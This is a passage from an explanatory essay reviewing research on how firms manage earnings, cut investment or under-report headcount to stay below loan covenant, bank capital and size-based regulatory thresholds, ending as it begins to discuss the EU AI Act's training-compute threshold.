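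The firm has also made the covenant harder to meet next year. If the business again produces an underlying $96m, the two reversals reduce EBITDA to $92m and leave the firm $8m short. In the earlier example, a gap was worth closing only up to $6m. Borrowing earnings from next year therefore suits a firm that has had one bad year, but if the problem lasts, it only postpones the violation and makes it larger.

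A change of accounting method can produce the same $4m. Suppose the firm charges the cost of its newest units against each sale and holds half a million older units that cost $8 less each to make. If it switches to charging the oldest units first, its costs for the year fall by $4m. Accounting rules require a firm to disclose such a switch, so a lender is more likely to notice it than a slightly lower provision. The change also has to affect the measure the covenant uses. A slower depreciation method, for example, raises profit and net worth but not EBITDA.

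Managers can also move a cost to another line without changing net profit, which accountants call classification shifting. Many loan contracts let the borrower ignore unusual costs, such as those of closing a factory, when it calculates EBITDA. If the firm relabels $4m of ordinary wages as restructuring costs, its EBITDA for the covenant rises by $4m to $100m. Fan, Thomas and Yu (2019), in *The Impact of Financial Covenants in Private Loan Contracts on Classification Shifting*, found that firms do this when at least one covenant based on EBITDA is close to its limit. Unlike a low provision, the shift doesn't reverse the next year. How much it helps depends on the definition of EBITDA that the borrower negotiated.

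### How researchers estimate abnormal accruals

A researcher who reads the published accounts can't tell whether the managers who chose 2% were exaggerating or had better customers that year. Researchers usually estimate a firm's normal accruals and treat the rest as abnormal. *Discretionary-Accruals Models and Audit Qualifications* lists six popular models for this. The simplest counts all accruals as the managers' choice, and several of the others follow a model by Jones (1991).

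Total accruals are profit minus the cash that operations brought in. The Jones model predicts them from the firm's assets at the start of the year (A), the change in its revenue (ΔREV) and its property, plant and equipment (PPE):

normal accruals / A = b₀·(1/A) + b₁·(ΔREV/A) + b₂·(PPE/A).

When revenue grows, customers usually owe the firm more, so b₁ tends to be positive. Property depreciates, which lowers profit but not cash, so b₂ is negative. Researchers estimate the three coefficients from the firm's own past data or, in the version that DeFond and Jiambalvo (1994) introduced, from other firms in the same industry.

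Suppose our firm started the year with $800m of assets, including $400m of property, and its revenue grew by $40m. If b₀ is zero, b₁ is 0.10 and b₂ is −0.06, its normal accruals are 0.10 × 40 − 0.06 × 400 = −$20m. The firm reports a profit of $30m and operating cash flow of $46.5m, so its actual accruals are −$16.5m and its abnormal accruals are $3.5m. The true amount was $4m, from the provision and the early sale. The model misses $0.5m because the early sale added $5m to revenue growth, a tenth of which the model counts as normal accruals. A modified version reduces this error by subtracting the growth in customers' unpaid bills from revenue growth.

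The estimate is also very noisy. If abnormal accruals at ordinary firms had a standard deviation of 5% of assets, that would be $40m for a firm of this size, far too much to pick out $3.5m. Averaging over many firms helps, but even if every firm in a sample did what this one did, researchers would need about 520 of them for the average to be two standard errors from zero. With 94 firms, the smallest average they could detect would be about 1% of assets, or $8m for our firm.

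A larger sample doesn't remove the bias in accrual models. A struggling firm may write off unsold stock, which makes its accruals unusually low, or wait longer for customers to pay, which makes them unusually high. Firms close to a covenant limit are often struggling, so their accruals can look abnormal even when managers have done nothing improper. The models also can't detect classification shifting, since it changes neither profit nor cash flow.

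### Tests on firms that had violated a covenant

DeFond and Jiambalvo studied 94 firms that had violated a covenant. HassabElnaby, Mosebach and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Technical Default Cost on Discretionary Accounting Decisions*, report that this early study found accruals that raised income before the violation, but inconsistent results for the year of the violation. Sweeney (1994) found that managers changed accounting methods to raise income both before the violation and in the same year. She suggested that managers who see a violation coming may still want higher earnings, because lenders might then impose lighter penalties.

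Other early studies found little or no evidence that covenants drive accounting choices. Healy and Palepu (1990) examined 126 firms close to a covenant that limited their dividends. The firms did not change their accounting methods much, but many more of them cut or skipped dividends, which was the covenant's purpose. DeAngelo and colleagues (1994) also found no support for the idea that covenants affect accounting choices.

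Samples of violators leave out every firm that successfully avoided a violation. HassabElnaby and colleagues argue that this works against finding any manipulation, because the firms with the most room to adjust their accounts will have avoided violation. That is probably true, but there is also a bias in the other direction. Some firms violate a covenant because they moved earnings from that year into the previous one to avoid a violation then. A sample of violators will contain too many of these firms, so high accruals in the year before a violation may be less common among firms near their limits generally.

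HassabElnaby and colleagues tried to explain the mixed results by asking how much managers expected to lose. They collected 221 firms that violated a covenant for the first time between 1994 and 2000, leaving out any that missed payments or soon went bankrupt. Managers who expected to lose more from a violation made more use of both accruals and changes of accounting method to raise income. This matches the role of K, the managers' expected loss, in the earlier model. Firms that relied more on one method of raising income relied less on the other, so a study of accruals alone would miss some of the firms that managed their earnings. One weakness is that the researchers inferred the expected loss from what lenders did afterwards, which assumes that managers could predict the lenders' response fairly well.

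Beneish, Press and Vargas studied 462 firms that went into technical default between 1983 and 1997. Computerwoche's *Don't like pump and dump?* reports that managers at 57% of them neither managed earnings nor traded their own firm's shares beforehand. At most of the other firms, managers traded well before the default and raised earnings at the same time. They may have wanted a good price for their shares and not been thinking much about the lender.

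### Closing the gap with real actions

Research costs reduce EBITDA in the year the firm spends the money, so putting off $4m of research raises EBITDA to $100m and leaves the firm with $4m more cash. If the firm uses the cash it saves to repay debt, it needs to put off only about $3.1m of research, because that leaves debt of $346.9m, about 3.5 times EBITDA of $99.1m. Putting off routine maintenance has the same effect.

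Cancelling the purchase of a new machine has a much weaker effect. Accountants spread the machine's cost over several years as depreciation, which EBITDA excludes. Cutting investment can therefore help only by reducing how much the firm has to borrow, and the firm in the example would have to cancel $14m of investment.

Overproduction is a less obvious method. Suppose the firm's factory has fixed costs of $40m a year, such as rent and supervisors' pay, and makes and sells a million units. Each unit's share of the fixed costs is then $40. If the factory makes about 111,000 more units than it sells, each unit's share falls to $36, and the costs set against this year's sales fall by $4m. The firm records that $4m as part of the value of its unsold stock.

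But the extra units cost $30 each in materials and wages, or $3.3m in total. If the firm borrows that amount, its ratio is 353.3/100, which is over the limit again. It would have to make about 153,000 extra units to comply, and would end the year with $4.6m more debt and a stock of goods that it may never sell.

A firm can also sell something. An idle building that fetches $14m pays off enough debt to bring the ratio down to 3.5. If the firm instead sells a shop that earns $2m a year, its EBITDA falls to $94m, which supports only $329m of debt, and the sale has to raise $21m. (Some firms repay debt just before the test date and borrow again soon after, which is a matter of timing.)

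Franz, HassabElnaby and Lobo (2014), in *Impact of proximity to debt covenant violation on earnings management*, compared firms that were close to a violation or already in technical default with firms that were far from one. They found more earnings management in the first group, through both accounting choices and real actions. This comparison is better than a sample of violators alone because it includes firms that stayed just inside their limits. The differences appeared mainly at firms with poor credit ratings and at firms that missed analysts' forecasts. Such firms have more to fear from their lenders, but their accruals and spending are also the most likely to be unusual for reasons other than earnings management.

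The firms with the strongest reason to avoid a violation also changed their methods after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law of 2002 that tightened the control of company accounts. They relied more on accounting choices before the act and more on real actions after it. Franz and colleagues also measured more total earnings management at these firms after the act. In terms of the earlier model, the law made accounting choices less attractive relative to real actions, and managers seem to have switched in response.

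*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports similar evidence from a survey and interviews of more than 400 executives. Managers said they would rather take real actions that could do long-term harm than make accounting choices within the rules, and 78% admitted giving up long-term value to keep earnings smooth. Duke's Fuqua School of Business, in *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, dates the survey to late 2003. So soon after Sarbanes-Oxley, executives may have found it easier to admit to delaying a project than to adjusting a provision.

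In their survey, Graham and colleagues found only modest evidence for motives connected with debt, and much more for a concern with the share price. *Lender Forbearance*, an article on how lenders enforce covenants, nevertheless cites the survey as evidence that managers make significant efforts to avoid violations. Both may be right, since most executives in a general survey are not close to a covenant limit and have little reason to think about one.

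### Investment and borrowing as the limit gets closer

Using data from 1997 to 2014, Adler (2021) found in *Financial Covenants, Firm Financing, and Investment* that American public firms borrow and invest less as they approach a limit on debt to EBITDA. They also use up cash, pay less to shareholders, employ fewer people, and are more likely to sell new shares.

Adler's main example is a firm with $260m of debt, $100m of earnings and a debt-to-earnings limit of 3.5, all typical of the sample. If its earnings fall by a quarter, its ratio rises from 2.6 to 3.47. Adler estimates that the loss of slack alone then lowers its yearly investment by 0.66% of assets, or about 15% of the usual amount. The estimate is this large because the formula uses the logarithm of slack, which falls very steeply near the limit. If earnings fell by 20% instead, the ratio would be 3.25 and the estimated cut would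 be about 6%. The 15% is therefore best taken as the effect on a firm with almost no slack left. In Adler's more direct comparison, the largest cuts were also at firms whose ratio was within 0.25 of the limit.

Lower earnings could also mean that a firm has fewer projects worth funding. Adler controlled for this as well as he could, then looked at firms that had only net worth covenants until a new contract added an earnings covenant. Before the change, their distance from the earnings limit they would later face had no significant effect on investment. Afterwards, firms closer to the limit invested less. The sample is small and the firms agreed to the new contracts, so the test is imperfect, but a shortage of good projects seems unlikely to explain why investment began to depend on distance from the limit in the year the limit was introduced.

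Covenants seem to reduce total investment more by making firms cautious before a violation than through the violations themselves. Adler calculated that covenants lowered investment in his sample by about 4%, and that nearly four-fifths of the reduction came from firms trying to stay clear of their limits. To get this figure, he had to assume that every firm would otherwise behave like those with the most slack.

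Adler also relied on the databases that had produced many false violations in the research described earlier. According to *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations*, estimated and true slack are fairly closely correlated. However, the errors are linked to whether the borrower made a loss and to its debt-to-EBITDA ratio, so they could bias his results as well as add noise.

Teoh (2023), in *Anticipating binding constraints*, avoided the problem by studying what managers said. Teoh searched 418,000 transcripts of public companies' quarterly calls with investors for forward-looking sentences about covenants. These sentences were most common in the quarter before a violation. When they appeared, the chance of a violation in the next quarter was 4.2 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 3.0%, so managers evidently have some warning.

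These firms cut capital spending by 0.12 percentage points, compared with 0.078 points for an actual violation. Even when no violation followed, they invested less than firms with similar profits whose managers had raised no concerns about covenants. This is consistent with some of them avoiding a violation by cutting back, but managers who raise such concerns may also know of other bad news.

Adler found that firms near their limits were more likely to sell new shares, but Teoh found that firms with worried managers raised less money from shareholders. The two measures pick out rather different firms, because managers' worries depend on expected earnings rather than the past earnings that determine slack. Investors may be willing to buy shares in a company with a high debt ratio, but not in one whose managers have just warned them about the coming year.

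Firms that could adjust their accounts more easily had less need to cut investment. In Adler's data, the link between slack and investment was weaker at firms with high abnormal accruals, and not statistically significant at those with the highest. Along with the change after Sarbanes-Oxley, this suggests that a lender that closes off the accounting choices should expect more real actions in their place, including some it won't like.

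### Two changes that came from outside the firm

Most of this evidence compares firms that differ in many ways besides their slack. A 2013 Israeli court ruling gives a cleaner test, because it created a threshold for some firms and not for others. Holders of bonds issued by IDB Pituach, a large holding company, asked a court to force it into bankruptcy. The company had made every payment and broken no covenant, but the bondholders argued that it owed more than it owned. The court held that bondholders could force such a company into bankruptcy, so any firm whose net worth fell below zero could now lose control to its creditors.

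Many Israeli bonds at the time had no meaningful financial covenants. *Creditor Rights, Implicit Covenants, and the Quality of Accounting Information* (Hamdani, Mugerman and colleagues, 2022) compared firms that had low net worth and no covenants with two groups that had little to fear from the ruling: firms that already had covenants, which were usually stricter, and firms with high net worth. When the court announced the ruling, the exposed firms' bonds rose in price and their shares fell, so investors evidently thought the ruling mattered.

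The exposed firms' reported net worth then rose sharply compared with the others'. Part of the rise came from selling new shares, especially at the firms with the lowest net worth. But the exposed firms' abnormal long-term accruals also rose, and their accounting became less cautious. Israeli firms followed international accounting standards, which leave managers a lot of judgment in valuing assets. A company with a net worth of minus $5m can get back above zero by raising $10m from shareholders or by finding an appraiser who values its office block $10m higher, but only the shareholders' money can help repay creditors.

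The exposed firms' earnings fell a few years later, as one would expect if they had shifted income from later years into earlier ones, and bond investors paid less attention to the earnings these firms reported. Hamdani and colleagues also found that bondholders recovered more from firms that defaulted after the ruling. So creditors gained from their new power, even though some firms responded by making their accounts less informative.

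By contrast, the American accounting change SFAS 160 moved some firms away from their limits. If one company owns 80% of another, the 20% that belongs to others is a minority interest. Companies used to report this outside their own equity, but from the end of 2008 they had to report most of it as equity. *Debt Covenants and Capital Structure* (2012) gives the extreme case of AES, an American power company with $18.1bn of debt and $3.7bn of equity, a debt-to-equity ratio of 4.93. Adding $3.4bn of minority interest to equity lowered the ratio to 2.57, although the company had not repaid any debt.

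Only 46 of 450 loan agreements made before the change protected the lender from this by defining net worth to exclude it. Firms close to their limits or already over them borrowed about 5.5% more than similar firms.

*Debt Covenants and Capital Structure* found that the borrowers spent the money on running the business, and some of it on dividends. Their investment did not rise, though Adler's results might suggest it would. Their profitability fell, but they also became less likely to default. The timing may explain much of this, because many firms in the financial crisis needed cash more than new machines. The covenants also differed, since these limited debt relative to equity and Adler studied limits relative to earnings.

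### What avoiding a violation costs

Dyreng and colleagues also used their pairs of firms with a similar risk of violation to study how these choices affect shareholders. Violations hurt shareholders because lenders used their new rights to make repayment more likely. The study found only limited evidence that managing accruals did shareholders much harm. Shareholders of high-risk firms that managed accruals and avoided a violation did better on average than shareholders of firms that violated a covenant without managing their earnings.

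Real actions were riskier for shareholders, who were worse off when a firm used them to manage earnings and still missed the result it wanted. In the $350m example, managers might cancel $4m of research in the autumn and then lose a customer worth $2m in December. They end the year with earnings of $98m, having given up the research and still breached the covenant. If they had lowered a provision instead, they would have lost much less, though next year's earnings would still suffer.

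These results are hard to reconcile with the good share returns that Nini and colleagues found after violations, perhaps because the two studies used different comparisons. Nini and colleagues compared violators' returns with the returns expected for their level of risk, while Dyreng and colleagues compared violators with firms that were at similar risk of a violation but avoided one. The firms that avoided a violation may also have had better prospects all along, and matching on risk can't rule that out. So it remains unclear whether shareholders gain or lose when managers avoid a violation.

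Dyreng and colleagues measured accounting performance and share returns, not the lender's losses. Their suggestion that managers may be acting in shareholders' interests answers the charge that managers only protect themselves, but it doesn't show that the lender got what it had bargained for. Even if shareholders gain, a firm that hides a bad year may keep control at the lender's expense.

### Improving the loan or only the ratio

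Lenders generally want borrowers to respond to a covenant. Sidley's *Private Credit Perspectives* (2026) describes covenants in private loans as a way to start a conversation while the borrower can still correct the problem. A firm that repays $14m of debt because it is close to its limit corrects the problem without needing that conversation. If it instead moves $4m of next year's earnings into this year, it delays the conversation and may be $8m short by the time it takes place.

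One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a lender who knew everything the managers know would consider the loan safer. The answers don't follow the line between accounting choices and real actions:

| What the firm does | Cash this year | Lender's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the bad-debt provision or records a sale early | No change | No change, but the lender finds out later |
| Relabels ordinary wages as restructuring | No change | No change, but the lender may be misled |
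| Puts off $4m of research | $4m saved | Lower at first, perhaps higher later |
| Makes 153,000 extra units with borrowed money | $4.6m spent | Higher |
| Sells an idle building and repays debt | $14m raised and repaid | Lower |
| Sells new shares and repays debt | $14m raised and repaid | Lower |

Overproduction is a real action that leaves the lender worse off. A lower provision for bad debts, by contrast, may be an honest correction if the firm's customers have become more reliable. The correction doesn't make the loan safer, but the loan was already safer than the old figures suggested, so the new ratio is more accurate. An outsider would find it hard to tell this correction from an optimistic guess until the customers pay.

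The clearest evidence of real improvement comes from credit rating thresholds, which don't shift control. The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) now tells many companies which financial ratios could lead it to lower their rating. Huang, Ozel and Wang (2025), in *The Determinants and Consequences of Financial Thresholds in Credit Ratings*, studied 1,331 American firms between 2008 and 2020 and found a break in the distribution of their ratios at these thresholds. They found none at artificial thresholds based on averages for the same rating and industry, so the break seems to come from the published thresholds.

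Firms with less room before a downgrade went on to borrow less, keep more equity, increase their sales faster and earn higher margins. S&P adjusts the companies' figures for pensions, leases and other items, which makes it harder to improve a ratio by relabelling. Some of the higher margins could still come from generous accruals, but the lower borrowing and faster sales growth are harder to explain as accounting. Some of the firms may also have been recovering from a bad year.

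Even so, firms with tighter thresholds crossed them more often than other firms did. Huang and colleagues found that S&P followed about 32% of crossings with a downgrade or a more negative outlook within a year, compared with 18% for firms in general. A firm in that position has a reason to improve its ratio, but it might not be downgraded if it fails, so an expensive real action is harder to justify than it would be under a covenant.

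## Clustering below regulatory size and capital thresholds

American banks face a rule called prompt corrective action, which works much like a loan covenant with a regulator in the lender's place. Congress passed it in 1991, after a wave of failures among savings institutions. It sorts banks into five categories by their capital, roughly the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer lose anything. As a bank's capital falls, the regulator restricts its managers more and more, until finally the regulator closes the bank and a receiver takes over.

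### Capital ratios that bring in a receiver

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, gives the ratios that applied during the financial crisis:

| Category | Total capital / risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital / risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital / average total assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
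| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 4% | Under 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 3% | Under 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

Tier 1 capital is mostly tangible equity. In risk-weighted assets, an ordinary business loan counts in full and a government bond counts little or not at all. A bank that misses any one of the three ratios is undercapitalised and must submit a plan to restore its capital. Regulators can then dismiss directors and officers, and they must generally close a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days. The current rule in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, adds a ratio for common equity but keeps the 2% threshold.

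Suppose a bank has $800m of risk-weighted assets and $68m of capital, a ratio of 8.5%. Its managers know that borrowers will never repay $10m of its loans. If they write off the whole amount, the ratio falls to 58/790, or 7.3%, which is below the 8% threshold and makes the bank undercapitalised. If they write off only $4.3m this year, the ratio stays just above 8%. They could also write off the full $10m and move $65m from other loans into government bonds as those loans are repaid. That reduces risk-weighted assets to $725m and brings the ratio back to 8%. Delaying the write-off leaves the bank as weak as it was, whereas cutting its lending makes it safer but leaves its customers with less credit.

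Weak banks used their discretion over the accounts in the financial crisis. *Bank Valuation and Accounting Discretion during a Financial Crisis* (Huizinga and Laeven, 2012) found that American banks carried real-estate assets at more than their market value. Banks with large holdings of mortgage-backed securities also set aside less for bad loans. The study shows that reported capital was too high at many troubled banks, but not that managers were aiming for 8% in particular.

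The regulators' own record is consistent with late recognition of losses. At the end of 2007, bad loans were already 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed, against 1% at healthy ones. By mid-2009 the figures were 11.3% and 3%. GAO counted 295 failures between 2006 and September 2010, and 25 of those banks never triggered prompt corrective action. Of the 270 that did, 40% were already significantly or critically undercapitalised when they first triggered it. Banks could fall straight into these lower categories because managers had hidden losses for as long as they could, or because property prices had suddenly collapsed. Regulators told GAO that banks had deteriorated faster than the rule was designed for.

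Of 252 failed banks, 82.5% had been on a regulatory watch list in the two years before they failed, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Much of the delay therefore came from using capital as the metric. In 1991, before the rule existed, GAO's *Bank Supervision* recommended a "tripwire system" tied to specific unsafe practices and reported that capital typically lagged behind a bank's problems. Congress nevertheless tied the mandatory steps mainly to capital. It let regulators move a bank down a category for unsafe practices, after a hearing, but many of the failed banks got no timely enforcement action of any kind. According to the consultancy FedFin, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, regulators still had not added the further triggers that GAO recommended in 2011.

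All 270 banks that failed after triggering the rule cost the deposit insurance fund money. Their median loss was 27.7% of assets, only slightly below the 29.1% at banks that failed without triggering it. *Fixing prompt corrective action* reports that failed banks' average loss rate was higher than before the rule, though the severity of the property crash may explain part of that.

Looking only at bank failures gives a one-sided picture of such a rule, because it may do the most good at banks that never come near the threshold. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which runs the fund, told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to avoid mandatory action. The number of banks in the three lowest capital categories fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, and GAO attributed this partly to a strong economy.

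### Measuring a pile and what firms gave up to join it

Many other rules impose duties on firms above a certain size. Researchers study these rules with a bunching estimator, which measures how many firms changed their size to stay below the threshold and by how much. The density tests described earlier show only whether a distribution jumps at the threshold.

The researcher sorts firms into bins by size, sets aside a window around the threshold, and fits a smooth curve to the bins outside it. The curve is often a polynomial,

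Cⱼ = a₀ + a₁·nⱼ + a₂·nⱼ² + …,

where nⱼ is the size of the firms in bin j and Cⱼ is the number of firms expected there. Extending the curve across the window gives an estimate of what the counts would have been without the rule. The excess mass is the actual count minus the expected count, added up over the bins just on the safe side. Every firm in the pile must have come from somewhere, so the researcher extends the far edge of the window until the shortage beyond the line equals the excess before it.

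Here are some invented counts for a rule that applies from 50 employees. The fitted line falls by two firms for each extra employee.

| Employees | 47 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 | 54 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected firms | 106 | 104 | 102 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 92 | 90 |
| Actual firms | 106 | 124 | 262 | 30 | 48 | 66 | 74 | 82 | 90 |

The excess is 20 + 160 = 180 firms. The shortage is 70 + 50 + 30 + 20 + 10, also 180, so the window ends at 54.

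To convert the counts into dollars, the researcher needs to know how much a firm loses by being smaller than it would like. Suppose that employing g people too few costs a firm $1,000 × g² a year, and that 49 is the largest size that avoids the rule. A firm that would otherwise have 50 employees loses $1,000 a year by staying at 49, and 70% of such firms do so. A firm that would have 51 loses $4,000, and about half of them stay at 49. A firm that would have 54 loses $25,000, and only 11% do. So roughly half of these firms would pay at least $4,000 a year to avoid the rule, and about one in nine would pay at least $25,000.

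Doubling the assumed cost of being too small would double every dollar estimate without changing the counts. The calculation also assumes that firms clustered just below the threshold really are smaller than they would otherwise have been. If they only reported a lower number, they faced only the risk of getting caught.

### The French 50-employee rule

In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council (an elected staff body with its own budget), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. It must also send the government monthly details of its employment contracts, and it faces higher costs if it dismisses ten or more people at once. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these rules using tax data on French firms from 1995 to 2007.

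They replaced the polynomial with a power law, which firm sizes usually follow. The number of firms with n employees is proportional to n raised to the power −β, which gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Among French manufacturers in 2000, β was about 1.8, but the data did not follow a single line. Too many firms had between about 46 and 49 employees, and too few had between 50 and 58. From 59 upwards, the line resumed with the same slope but at a lower level. A fixed cost of crossing the threshold could explain the excess and the shortfall, but only a cost that rises with each employee would lower the whole line beyond them.

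If T is the height of the lower line as a share of where the original line would have been, the rule raises the cost of labour by a factor of

τ = T^(−(1 − θ)/(β − 1)).

Here θ measures how fast output rises with the workforce. The main assumption is θ = 0.8, which means that doubling the workforce raises output by 74%, and the exponent is −0.25. A drop in the line of about 9% (T = 0.913) then gives τ = 1.023, so the rule costs as much as a 2.3% tax on wages. If θ is 0.5, firms change size less in response to labour costs, so the same drop implies a larger tax of 5.9%. Across the values of θ that Garicano and colleagues tried, the estimate ranged from 0.7% to 5.9%.

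"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution: Evidence from France" estimates that labor rules that begin at 50 employees cost the French economy about 3.4% of GDP if wages can't fall enough to offset them, and 1.3% if wages can. With flexible wages, almost all of the loss is the cost of carrying out the duties. Firms being the wrong size accounts for only 0.02% of GDP, so the loss from avoidance is small in that case, despite the striking cluster of firms with 49 employees.

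Several findings suggested that firms really were limiting their hiring. About 12% of firms stayed at exactly 49 employees for two years in a row, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52. Just below the threshold, annual hours per worker were about 3.6% higher than expected and investment per worker also rose, as if firms were getting more work done without hiring.

*Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) models the rule as a one-off cost, paid when a firm first reaches 50 employees, plus a yearly payroll tax. A firm that has already paid the one-off cost should have less reason to stop at 49. But Garicano and colleagues found that firms that had employed 50 or more people at some point in the previous five years still tended to stop at 49, so the cost is probably not purely one-off.

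Some owners might instead split a firm of 60 employees into two firms of 30. Garicano and colleagues found the same break at 50 among firms that belonged to no group, so splitting can't be the main explanation. But the break became weaker when they added up the employees in each group, which may mean that some groups had divided their staff between subsidiaries. Legislators can deal with this by counting the whole group as one employer, and they face a similar choice in AI law over what counts as one training run.

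### How much of the French pile is under-reported headcount

Garicano and colleagues thought misreporting was unlikely to matter much, because workers are harder to hide than income and employers who lied to the authorities faced fines and even prison. In 2009 the state had 2,190 inspectors, about one for every hundred firms with ten or more employees.

However, the headcount in their main data is what employers write on their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, instead counted employees from social security records, using the tax return's own definition, the average of the headcounts at the end of each quarter. Employers file these records for each worker, usually through certified payroll software, and face heavy fines for errors. The cluster of firms at 49 employees disappeared when headcount was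 measured this way.

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, compared each firm's declared number of employees with its true number. They report that the share of firms declaring too few employees jumps from about 50% to 70% as the true number reaches 50. Under-reporting by one employee becomes more common at 50, by two at 51, and by three at 52, which in each case makes the declared figure 49.

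Askenazy and colleagues looked for a pattern of over-reporting to match the under-reporting and did not find one, which is the best evidence that much of the under-reporting is deliberate. Inaccurate databases hid a real break in the covenant research, and a noisy social security count might similarly hide French firms that stop at 49. If so, some firms with 49 employees would appear in the records with 51 and look as if they were under-reporting by two, but just as many would appear with 47 and look as if they were over-reporting by two.

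Firms also ran little risk in misreporting their headcount. The figure on the tax return has no direct effect on a firm's tax, so tax inspectors had little reason to check it. Labour inspectors use a different, legal definition that counts full-time equivalents, and for most duties a firm had to exceed the limit in at least 12 months out of three years. Employees and trade unions could not work out from public sources whether a firm had done so. They could look up the declared headcount, which was often available online, but it would show 49 employees.

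The share of firms with a works council rises from about 25% to 60% when declared size goes above 49 employees. Askenazy and colleagues conclude that firms follow the rules for the size they declare. This result alone would also fit firms that really had stopped at 49 and reported it accurately, so the argument depends more on the absence of firms that over-report their size.

Garicano and colleagues did look at the social security records, where they found a weaker break but similar cost estimates. The two teams did not study quite the same firms, since the main French estimates cover manufacturers, and the full-time-equivalent figures available to Garicano and colleagues left out almost a quarter of jobs. Even so, the 2.3% now looks doubtful as a measure of lost growth, because it comes from a model in which firms above the threshold obey the law and firms just below it report their size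 accurately. Askenazy and colleagues also followed firms over time and found signs that the threshold has only limited effects on growth. Their results don't show that the duties are cheap, since firms may under-report their size to avoid expensive duties.

### Bank assets, share values and mergers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter rules on American banks once their assets passed $10bn, including a cap on debit card fees, and stricter rules again at $50bn. *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) compared banks just below these thresholds with banks further away, before and after the act, and found that those just below grew more slowly afterwards. A real change in behaviour is a more likely explanation than misreporting, because a bank can hardly hide a billion dollars of assets from examiners who go through its books.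 A bank that crosses a threshold has reason to go well past it, for example by buying a competitor, because complying with many of the new rules costs a bank with $10.1bn of assets nearly as much as one with $15bn.

Several American securities rules depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found that companies bunch below several of these thresholds. From this bunching, they estimated that disclosure and governance rules cost the median public company a total of 4.1% of its market value. They concluded that these costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies. The stock market sets the share price, so a company can't just report a lower float, but it can keep its float down by issuing fewer shares, buying some back, or leaving more of them with insiders.

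American firms must notify the antitrust authorities before a merger above a certain value, and in 2001 Congress raised the main threshold from $15m to $50m. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) found that investigations of the newly exempt deals then fell almost to zero and that mergers between competitors in this range rose sharply. Comparing mergers before and after the change avoids having to guess what a smooth distribution of deal sizes would look like. The finding concerns which mergers firms chose to make once nobody was checking them in advance, and it doesn't establish that buyers cut a $52m price to $49m to avoid notification. A buyer planning several acquisitions could, however, keep each one small.

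### Round numbers and slow adjustment

Legislators often set thresholds at round numbers, which people also favour when they estimate or set targets. An owner who isn't sure of the headcount may write 50, and a company may aim for $10bn in assets without thinking about regulation. Whether this looks like avoidance depends on the wording of the rule. Extra firms at exactly 50 look like avoiders if duties start above 50, but if duties start at 50, those firms are subject to them and hide some of the avoidance. In France, firms cluster at 48 and 49 employees, which rounding would not explain, and Garicano and colleagues found no similar bulge just below 50 in the United States.

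When a rule's threshold is a round number, researchers can estimate how much clustering to expect from rounding alone by looking at round numbers where no rule applies. They can also check whether the clustering appears when the rule takes effect and moves when the threshold moves.

Slow adjustment is a different problem, because hiring and dismissing people costs money and firms often keep the same headcount for a while. Firms that stopped at 49 because of an old rule may still be there after it has gone. But this inertia should also keep firms at 47 or 52, and the French data show far more of them staying at 49. In simulations by Garicano and colleagues, slow adjustment mostly filled in the dip in the number of firms just above the threshold. A growing firm that can't hire 15 people at once may spend a year at 53 on its way to 65. The estimator would count it as a firm that didn't mind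 the rule, and so understate how much firms wanted to avoid it.

### Who holds the record

Some ways of staying below a threshold cost the firm more than others, and some work only if nobody checks the figures it reports.

| Response | What the firm gives up | Does it depend on who holds the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Growing less | Profitable business | No, the true figure is below the line |
| Splitting into units | Some control, plus the cost of separate accounts | Partly; it fails if the law counts the whole group and someone can link the units |
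| Making smaller acquisitions | Larger deals it would have preferred | Little, unless the authority adds related deals together |
| Under-reporting headcount | Little, if nobody compares the records | Yes, the firm must supply the number that others rely on |
| Delaying loan losses | Usually a larger loss later | Yes, the bank must know more about its loans than the examiner does |

The French state already had an accurate count of almost every firm's employees in its social security system, but it didn't use that count to enforce the 50-employee rule. A firm could therefore report the correct number to one office and 49 to another. Comparing the two numbers would make under-reporting much riskier. Some of the firms now declaring 49 employees would then set up a works council. Others might stop hiring, in which case the rule would begin to have the effect on growth that economists had inferred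 from the false figures.

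## Training compute thresholds and the ways to stay under them

A regulator often has no independent record of a developer's training compute, whereas the French state had a second count of firms' employees. Legislators also have to decide which operations count, because a developer uses its computers for many purposes while building a model.

### The thresholds in force

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. The law presumes a model is in this class if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. That figure was still in the law as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

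The provider of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the compute suggests. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore less certain to avoid these duties than a borrower at 3.49 times EBITDA is to avoid a covenant breach.

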